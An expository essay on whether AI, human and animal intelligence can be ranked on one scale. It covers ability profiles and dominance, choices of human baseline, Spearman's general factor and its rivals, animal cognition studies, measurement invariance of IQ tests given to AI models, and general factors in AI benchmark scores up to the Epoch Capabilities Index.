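# Whether AI, Human and Animal Intelligence Can Be Ranked on One Scale

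## What ranking one intelligence above another requires

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) is smarter than people is an everyday question, and it has the same form as the question whether one person is taller than another. Height is one quantity, so of any two people either one is taller or they are equally tall. The linear model of intelligence is the assumption that intelligence works in roughly the same way: one line, running from less to more intelligent, has a place for every intelligent being, whether human, animal or machine. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe the model in order to argue against it, and they note how much discussion of AI depends on it. A graph of exponentially growing intelligence has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. Without an order on the second axis there is nothing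 to plot. (Exponential growth in fact needs more than an order, since "twice as intelligent" means something only if intelligence has units and a zero.)

The usual version of the line has three stages of AI. Narrow AI performs one task or a few, sometimes far better than any person; the chess program Deep Blue is the standard example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. Deep Blue ranks below humans on this line, although it beats them at chess, because it can do nothing else. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how much breadth of ability counts relative to depth.

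Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Much of the paper treats intelligence as an amount. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In an aside, Good cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and added that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. By Good's definition, such a whale would have to outdo the cleverest human at designing machines. The aside makes sense only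 if having more neurons means ranking higher on a single scale.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the stages more fully. In the passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, an AI system first reaches rough parity with a human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally attains "strong superintelligence", far above that combined level. But Bostrom's account does not fully fit the linear model. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, the book describes three forms of superintelligence: one works much faster than people, one consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Each form is especially good at its own kind of task.

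### Profiles, dominance and weights

An ability profile is the list of a system's levels of performance, one for each kind of task. Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, take three tests marked from 0 to 100:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 50 | 55 | 15 | 40 | 33.75 |

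One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. X and Y both dominate Z. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X is better at tasks 1 and 2 and Y is better at task 3.

Ranking X and Y requires an aggregate score, a single number made by weighting and combining the entries of a profile. The last two columns give two such scores, which rank X and Y differently. X leads by 63.3 to 60 when the tasks are weighted equally, but Y leads by 60 to 52.5 when task 3 gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. If tasks 1 and 2 always share the remaining weight equally, the lead changes when task 3 carries five thirteenths of the total, or about 38%. The test results can't settle whether the weight should be above or below that point, so someone has to decide how much task 3 matters.

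This holds for any number of tasks. If system A has scores a₁ to aₙ, system B has scores b₁ to bₙ, and the weights are w₁ to wₙ, the gap between their weighted averages is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

If A dominates B, it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one, so it has the higher weighted total under every set of positive weights. If their profiles differ and neither dominates, each is better than the other on at least one task, and either can be made the winner by putting nearly all the weight on a task where it is better. One system therefore ranks above the other under every set of positive weights if and only if it dominates the other.

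Some real systems do dominate others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) graded OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-5 scored higher in seven domains and the same in three, so it dominates GPT-4 on those ten, and no weighting of them could put GPT-4 ahead. This result depends on the choice of domains, because adding one in which GPT-4 did better would end the dominance.

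### Units and ways of combining

The choice of units can change a ranking based on an aggregate score, just as the choice of weights can, but it is easier to miss. If the examiner marks task 3 out of 200 instead of 100, X's profile becomes (90, 80, 40) and Y's becomes (60, 60, 120). Y now leads by 80 to 70 on average, although the performances and the equal weights have not changed.

More natural changes of unit have the same effect. Some tests report the percentage of correct answers, and others report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. Suppose few people do well at task 1, so that a mark of 90 beats 97% of people and a mark of 60 beats 95%, while on the other two tasks the percentages equal the marks. X's 30-point lead on task 1 then shrinks to 2 points, and Y wins overall by 71.7 to 65.7. Neither way of reporting is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which charts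 human and AI results together on several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems), cautions that readers can compare the two scores within a row but not scores from different rows. Dominance needs only the comparisons within rows, so it holds under any change of units that keeps the order on each task.

The ranking also depends on how the entries are combined. An ordinary average lets strength at one task make up for weakness at another. A geometric mean, which for three tasks is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is pulled down more by low scores. With equal weights it gives X 52.4 and Y 60, reversing the order that the ordinary average produced. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies several such rules to the ten GPT-5 domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. The ordinary average is 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues report a total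 of 57%), the geometric mean 16%, and the harmonic mean, a stricter rule still, 0%. The low figures come largely from one domain, long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. The geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaces that zero with a very small positive number.

Fourati prefers the stricter rules, arguing that a system that fails completely at something essential is not general. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this objection. They write that other weightings could be reasonable and that their total could mislead, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, arguing that any single scale of this kind is arbitrary.

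### Three claims about order

Disputes over whether intelligence forms a scale often conflate three claims. The strongest is the linear model, in which any two minds are either about equal or one is more intelligent than the other. A much weaker claim is that some pairs can be ranked. X and Z can be, and so can GPT-5 and GPT-4 on the ten domains above, but X and Y can't be ranked until somebody picks weights. Mathematicians call an ordering like this, which ranks some pairs but not others, a partial order.

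The claim that one system surpasses another at everything is a claim of dominance about that pair, and it needs no common scale. Take a fourth system, W, with scores of 95, 85 and 70. W dominates both X and Y, although neither X nor Y dominates the other. One can check this task by task without deciding how many points on task 1 are worth a point on task 3. Someone can therefore reject the linear model and still consistently expect AI to surpass humans at everything.

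The best-known definitions of superintelligence are closer to dominance than to a position on a line. Good defines it as a machine that surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades performance separately in each domain, from subhuman through "par-human" to strongly superhuman and optimal. He calls a system superintelligent only if it is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal performance is enough because in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, perfect play only draws against a competent human and nothing can do better.

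Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, now the usual one, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Applying "greatly" requires some measure of distance within each domain, but not across domains. "Virtually" allows exceptions, and strictly speaking a single exception rules out dominance, but this matters little in practice if the remaining lead is broad. Suppose an AI system is 30 points ahead of a person on 99 tasks and 30 points behind on one. The person wins on a weighted average only if that one task carries more than half of the total weight, and few people would defend such a weighting unless all the other tasks depended on that one.

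### Which humans

All of this treats the human side as a single known profile. In practice "human level" may refer to the average adult, to an expert, to the best human at each task, or to humanity working together. The table sets system W, with its scores of 95, 85 and 70, against invented figures for each:

| Human baseline | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 50 | 50 | 50 | W dominates |
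| An expert in task 3 | 50 | 50 | 90 | Neither dominates |
| Best human at each task | 98 | 92 | 90 | The baseline dominates W |
| Humanity working together | 99 | 99 | 99 | The baseline dominates W |

W is the same in every row, but it is above human level, not comparable with it, or below it, depending on the row.

Definitions of AGI mostly stay near the top of this table. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each of ten mental faculties, the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Hendrycks and colleagues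 define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, rather than the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. But a score of 100% on their scale represents mastery of every tested area, which an ordinary graduate does not have. The scale also stops at 100%, so a system gets no extra credit for being far better than any human at arithmetic.

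An earlier framework from Google DeepMind, "Levels of AGI", grades AI systems by comparing their performance with that of humans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its thresholds: a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one exceeds all humans. Because the percentiles refer to skilled adults, even the 50th is a harder test than the median of the general population.

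The expert row can mean one expert for all the tests or a different expert for each. An expert in tax law is usually an average chemist, so using a new expert for every test creates a composite that no living person matches. A system may lose to this composite while beating each of the experts at most things. The best human at each task is the extreme case. Bostrom has also used this kind of standard. Wilks (2019) quotes a preliminary definition in which superintelligent intellects greatly outperform "the best current human minds" across many general domains.

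Ranking an AI against humanity working together changes the unit of comparison from an individual to a group. A research institute can finish projects that none of its members could finish alone. Anyone who compares one running copy of an AI model with such an institute should say whether the AI side may also use many copies.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ widely and nobody has settled on one set of tasks or one way of adding them up. Those premises are right, but comparisons with humans can still be meaningful, since anyone can name a baseline and test against it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera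 Briones then takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The claim covers only "many" tasks, so a system could satisfy it and still do much worse than the adult at others.

A comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools. They admit this has an awkward result, since the same model then seems more intelligent with better software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At the least, they say, the human participants should have the same tools. Bostrom's human baseline likewise includes the information sources and technological aids available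 in developed countries in 2014. The aids available today include AI systems. If people may use the AI system being tested, they can match it on most tasks by handing it the work, and the comparison no longer measures the two separately.

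## The general factor in human and animal test scores

The strongest scientific case for treating intelligence as one quantity comes from tests on people. Someone who does well on one mental test usually does well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this the positive manifold: scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the individuals tested. (A correlation of 1 means that two tests place people in exactly the same relative positions, and a correlation of 0 means that a score on one is no guide to a score on the other.)

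The positive manifold makes the choice of weights less important. If people who are good at task 1 are mostly good at tasks 2 and 3 as well, different weightings will rank people in much the same order.

### Spearman's correlations

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that schoolchildren graded as more intelligent also tended to do better on sensory tests. At a village school, three people graded 24 children for intelligence, and Spearman tested how well each child could tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights. All nine correlations between a grading and a sensory test were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38.

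Spearman thought the true correlation was much higher than the observed 0.38, because measurement errors pull correlations towards zero. The gradings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the sensory tests at only 0.25. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures, which gives 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. A correlation can't exceed 1, and Spearman took the true value to be 1. This was a bold conclusion to draw from 24 children, since errors in a small, uncertain divisor have a large effect on the result.

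At a second school, Spearman had examination results in four subjects, a ranking of musical ability and a test of how well pupils could tell pitches apart. The pitch figures come from the 22 boys, out of 33, who were taking music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
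| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| **Loading on g** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Musical ability correlates more strongly with Classics than with telling notes apart.

The general factor (g) is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what such scores share. To extract it, suppose that each score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on g and one that is specific to the test:

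score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part.

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how closely the test tracks g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, any two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Three tests are then enough to find the loadings. For Classics, English and pitch, the square of the Classics loading is 0.78 × 0.66/0.54, or about 0.95, so the loading is 0.98. Dividing the correlations of Classics with English (0.78) and with pitch (0.66) by this loading gives loadings of 0.80 for English and 0.68 for pitch.

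Three correlations can always be matched almost exactly in this way, so they don't test the model. Fitting fifteen correlations with only six loadings does test it. The last row of the table gives the loadings that best fit all fifteen, and multiplying them in pairs reproduces every correlation to within about 0.06. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, which is 92% for Classics, 42% for music and 63% on average over the six tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in modern test batteries.

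These correlations are high enough that, for most pairs of people, the choice of tests has little effect on who scores higher overall. Suppose one examiner averages Classics, maths and pitch, and another averages French, English and music, with every score in standard units. The correlations in the table imply that their totals correlate at 0.86, even though they share no tests. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the examiners will disagree about which of two boys ranks higher in roughly one pair out of six. Krakauer cites evidence that g factors from large, independently built modern batteries correlate above 0.95, which would reduce disagreement to about one pair in ten.

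### From one factor to a hierarchy

Researchers soon saw that one factor could not explain all the correlations between tests. Even Spearman found that two Latin exercises had something in common beyond what they shared with two French exercises, and the same was true of the French pair. Later researchers used more varied tests and found larger clusters of this kind. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with one another more strongly than their loadings on g predict.

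Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed two broad abilities in place of one. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and skill. The two correlate strongly, but fluid intelligence peaks at around age 20 and then slowly declines, while crystallised intelligence holds steady or grows through adulthood. A person's total score can therefore stay the same while the balance between the two changes. Cattell and John Horn later added other broad abilities, including visual-spatial and quantitative reasoning.

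John Carroll surveyed the factor-analytic studies and arranged their results in three layers. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and g at the top. Cattell and Horn, unlike Carroll, thought it was a mistake to put a general factor above the broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on this theory, but their total is a sum of domain scores. It is not a g score, because calculating one would require loadings estimated from a population.

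### What g is

Hardly anyone disputes that test scores correlate, but psychologists still disagree about why. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical factor, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains the correlations. Spearman believed in such a capacity and compared it to mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the best-known later defender of g, suggested that it reflects the speed or efficiency of neural processes.

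Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability. For example, a mind might have 100 independent processes. Each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 50 work. Two tests then share 25 processes on average, so their scores correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. If each test uses 80 processes, the average overlap is 64 and the correlation rises to 0.8. If complex tests use more processes than simple ones, this would explain why they tend to have higher loadings on g. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on this sampling theory, the positive correlations between scores are essentially a product of imperfect tests. They would vanish if psychologists could test one process at a time.

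Process overlap theory is a recent version of the same idea. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives its premise that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. General processes, such as those that control attention, contribute to many kinds of task, while specific processes contribute only to verbal or only to spatial tasks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes a further assumption that strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but nothing can make up for a weak general process. Poor control of attention would therefore lower a person's scores on many tests, which is enough to make the scores correlate.

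According to a third explanation, mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another develop. A child with a good memory picks up words quickly, for example, and a large vocabulary then makes it easier to learn to reason. Two adults could reach the same IQ from different starting points.

Each explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. Sampling theory suggests that similar tests should correlate most, but repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while vocabulary and abstract pattern puzzles correlate strongly. Critics of mutualism point out that the tests with the highest loadings on g also tend to be the most heritable, which they find hard to reconcile with a factor that emerges during development. Supporters of the single-capacity view still don't agree on what the capacity is. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, because Spearman's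 model and the sampling model fit them equally well.

The dispute affects whether g could serve as a scale for all minds. If one capacity causes human scores to correlate, it makes sense to ask how much of that capacity a chimpanzee or an AI model has. If g is a by-product of how human mental processes overlap or develop, a mind made of different processes may have no position on that scale.

Under any of these explanations, g describes differences between individuals. An ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no differences in scores, so g can't reflect it, however important it is. For example, the ability to hold a conversation is one of the largest differences between humans and other animals, but it contributes little to differences in IQ because nearly all adults have it.

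### Evidence from animals

Researchers look for a general factor in another species by giving many of its members the same set of tasks and correlating the results. Matzel and colleagues have done this repeatedly with mice, using five tasks that target different kinds of learning. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the mice's scores correlated positively across all five tasks, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance. Mice that did well on these tasks also tended to do well on measures of working memory, as people with high g do.

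The pigeon paper cites a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), among others, for the claim that researchers have usually found a general factor when they looked for one in a wide variety of species. Most of the bird species tested fit this pattern, but song sparrows are an exception. Researchers needed two factors to describe the sparrows' scores, and some tasks did not load on the first. This may be because individual sparrows' scores varied a good deal from year to year.

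The percentages make animals and humans look more alike than they may be. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives a range of 30 to 60% for animal studies and about 40% for humans. But these figures depend on the number of tasks. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for

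(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the total. With five tasks that don't correlate at all, this is already 20%. A share of 40% requires correlations of only 0.25 with five tasks, but 0.36 with fifteen. If the mouse figures are shares of this kind, they imply average correlations of roughly 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.61 in Spearman's table. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes the usual criterion for an animal g factor: every task loads positively on it, and it accounts for more than 30% of the variance. In a five-task battery, correlations of 0.13 are enough to meet that criterion.

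An animal factor may also be less general than its name suggests. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that one mechanism, such as learning by association, could affect performance on several tasks in a battery. This objection has some force against the mouse studies, since all five tasks involve learning. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* rightly treats a common factor in dogs as a purely statistical construct until other evidence validates it. As a first check, the researchers tested whether dogs with high scores were also more inclined to explore and more attracted to new things.

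A general factor within a species does not show that one species ranks above another. Some mice may be better than other mice at every task, even if the average mouse does better than the average pigeon on one task and worse on the next. A general factor between species would require the species that do well on one task to do well on others too. Mixing groups can also reverse a correlation. In one of Spearman's small series, children with finer senses appeared to be less intelligent, with a corrected correlation of −0.39. The correlation became +0.41 once Spearman allowed for age.

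*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, cites a meta-analysis of several primate genera that supports a general factor between species. It also warns that the correlations might come from spurious sources rather than shared mental mechanisms. For instance, species that are calmer around people might do better on every laboratory task.

The psychologist Euan Macphail took the opposite view, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in general intelligence. If he is right, fish, pigeons and chimpanzees would tie on a scale of general intelligence, although individuals within each species may still vary. The hypothesis is hard to refute. One species may do worse than another because it sees the test objects poorly, cares less about the reward or can't easily make the required movement. A researcher would have to rule out all such explanations before concluding that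 the species is less intelligent.

### Comparing different populations

The difficulty with comparing species is a general one. A test score indicates a trait only through the relationship between the two, and that relationship may differ between populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the relationship for item i of a test as

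Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the score, ξ the underlying trait, λᵢ the loading and εᵢ random error. The constant αᵢ is the score that someone at the zero point of the trait would get on average. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If αᵢ is 10 points higher in one group, its members score 10 points more with no more of the trait. If λᵢ is zero in that group, the item tells us nothing about the trait there.

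Tests of memory for digits show how this could happen with AI. A person hears a string of digits and must remember it, but a language model receives the digits as text that stays available as it answers. A perfect score is impressive in a person because most people forget, but it need not indicate the same ability in the model.

IQ tests show the problem most plainly, because an IQ score is defined as a position among people. Test-makers scale the results so that the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Only about one person in a thousand scores 145 or higher, which is three standard deviations above average. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for six AI models from 2023 and 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers.

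| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o scored 83 points higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning, which consists of visual puzzles. If these two scores were unrelated among people, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 21 points, so a gap of 83 would be almost four standard deviations. The scores are in fact positively correlated, which makes such a gap even rarer. GPT-4o's three scores average 116, which in a person would suggest someone fairly bright in most respects, but this average doesn't describe GPT-4o's abilities.

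The low visual scores are out of date. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested newer models on similar tasks of their own, which have no human norms. Accuracy at completing patterns rose from 29% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and accuracy at spotting what was missing from a picture rose from 53% to 80%. They suggest that the gap between language and vision may reflect limits of the models' architecture. Their results only partly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on algebra puzzles whether they came as text or as images.

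Training gives another reason to doubt that the scores mean the same thing. A vocabulary test is a useful sign of general ability in people partly because nobody has time to memorise the dictionary, so those who know many words have usually learned them through reading and reasoning. A developer can train a model on definitions directly. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that training removes the correlations that make such tests predictive in humans. Similar caution predates language models. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) tested ConceptNet 4, a system built around common-sense knowledge, on the verbal part of a preschool IQ test. It did best on vocabulary and similarities, and worst on word reasoning and on the comprehension questions that draw most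 on common sense. The researchers denied that it had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

The most direct statistical evidence that invariance fails comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard personality inventory to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the five-factor pattern found in human answers. The questionnaire still passed the usual check for internal consistency, so a researcher who ran only that check would have missed the problem. This doesn't show that IQ tests fail in the same way. To check, researchers would need to estimate loadings from a suitable sample of AI systems, but as Sühr and colleagues point out, nobody has settled whether one model counts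 as an individual or as a population, or what a representative sample would be. Some researchers have estimated a general factor from samples of AI models, but it describes differences among those models and doesn't place them on the human scale.

Another check is whether scores predict anything outside the test. Human g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not always have better ratings. This is fairly weak evidence, because people may prefer an answer for its style.

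When invariance fails, scores are still meaningful for comparing performance on individual tasks. If GPT-4o defines words better than 98% of people under the same scoring rules, it is better than they are at that task. But without invariance, tested abilities are not a sound basis for predicting untested ones. A psychologist who knew only that a person scored 141 on verbal comprehension could reasonably expect an above-average score on visual puzzles. For GPT-4o, that prediction would have been wrong by more than 40 points.

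## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

It may be possible to rank AI models against one another even without a scale that includes people. To find out, researchers have borrowed the psychologists' method, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests, and correlated the benchmark scores across models. As with people's test scores, the higher the correlations, the less a ranking depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

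Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In March 2024 it listed results for 3,862 language models. Many were near-copies of one another, and counting them separately could inflate the correlations. They removed near-copies in three ways, the strictest of which left 591 models, and all three samples gave similar results.

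The 12 tests covered common-sense and quantitative reasoning, reading, mathematics, and specialised knowledge such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a mathematics test had the highest loading on it, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, in line with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

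The factor may look stronger in models than in people partly because of the tests. Many have hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so measurement error does little to lower the correlations. The battery was also narrow, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for human verbal tests, a similarly narrow set. But even the strictest sample may include models derived from the same base model, because models were distinguished by name and size.

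Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor (the correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54), although the gains shrank as models grew. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has learned from its training data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing.

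### Changes in the factor over time

Krakauer asked whether the factor stays the same as developers change how they build models. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because nobody ran the newest tests on the oldest models and developers no longer report results on the oldest tests. Only 19 models have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

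The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance among these 19 models. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because randomly shuffling the scores 10,000 times never produced a component that large. The gap between this 90% and the 65.6% in Ilić and Gignac comes partly from a difference in method. The 65.6% excludes whatever the knowledge and reading tests share with one another beyond the general factor, while a first principal component includes some of it. The 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac have an average correlation of 0.73, so the first principal component of their data must account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75%, of the variance.

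Krakauer gives three reasons why such figures may overstate how much models' abilities have in common. The most obvious is that each model is designed to improve on the last, so later models tend to be better at everything. Scores on any set of tests will correlate across a sample like that. Models are also trained on much of the same internet text, and may do well on the same tests for that reason. Finally, developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, so they work to raise those scores together.

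The effect of time is the easiest of these to remove. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores. After this correction, all ten correlations were still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. The correction does not remove the effects of shared training data or of developers aiming at known tests.

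Krakauer then divided the models by period:

| Period | Models with four benchmarks | First component | Models with five benchmarks | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 7 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | | |

The four-benchmark version leaves out GPQA Diamond. Krakauer attributes the peak to every developer following the same recipe of larger models and more data. The decline came as developers specialised, above all with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many intermediate steps before answering.

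The last figure, 64%, comes from four models and is close to meaningless on its own. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average by chance. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to run the shuffling test. A second factor, which might separate reasoning from recall, was not statistically significant in any sample large enough to test.

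The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better supported, with seven models in each period and a significant first component in both. Krakauer argues that the fall must reflect real divergence between models, because models from the same period are about the same age. This is more convincing for the later period, which lasted about six months, than for the earlier one, which lasted over a year. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When models approach full marks, their scores differ less and random error accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlations even if the models are as alike as before. Seven models per period are too few to tell which explanation is right. The decline also did not appear when Krakauer kept old models in the sample and added new ones one at a time in order of release. The first component on four benchmarks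 then stayed above 90% throughout.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. But most of this negative correlation is an inevitable result of the subtraction. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be near −1/4. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. Hard reasoning and routine execution therefore seem to vary somewhat independently, although 19 models are too few to establish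 this.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Missing scores make it hard to rank models across several years. A benchmark that separated the models of 2021 is too easy for those of 2026, and every model of 2021 would have scored zero on a current one. Schools face a milder version of this problem when pupils sit different exams, and they use a statistical method called item response theory to compare the pupils. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a full table.

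The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model m has one ability, C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score of m on b = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability around that point. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if other models connect them. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and C both have scores on another, B's scores link A to C.

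Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

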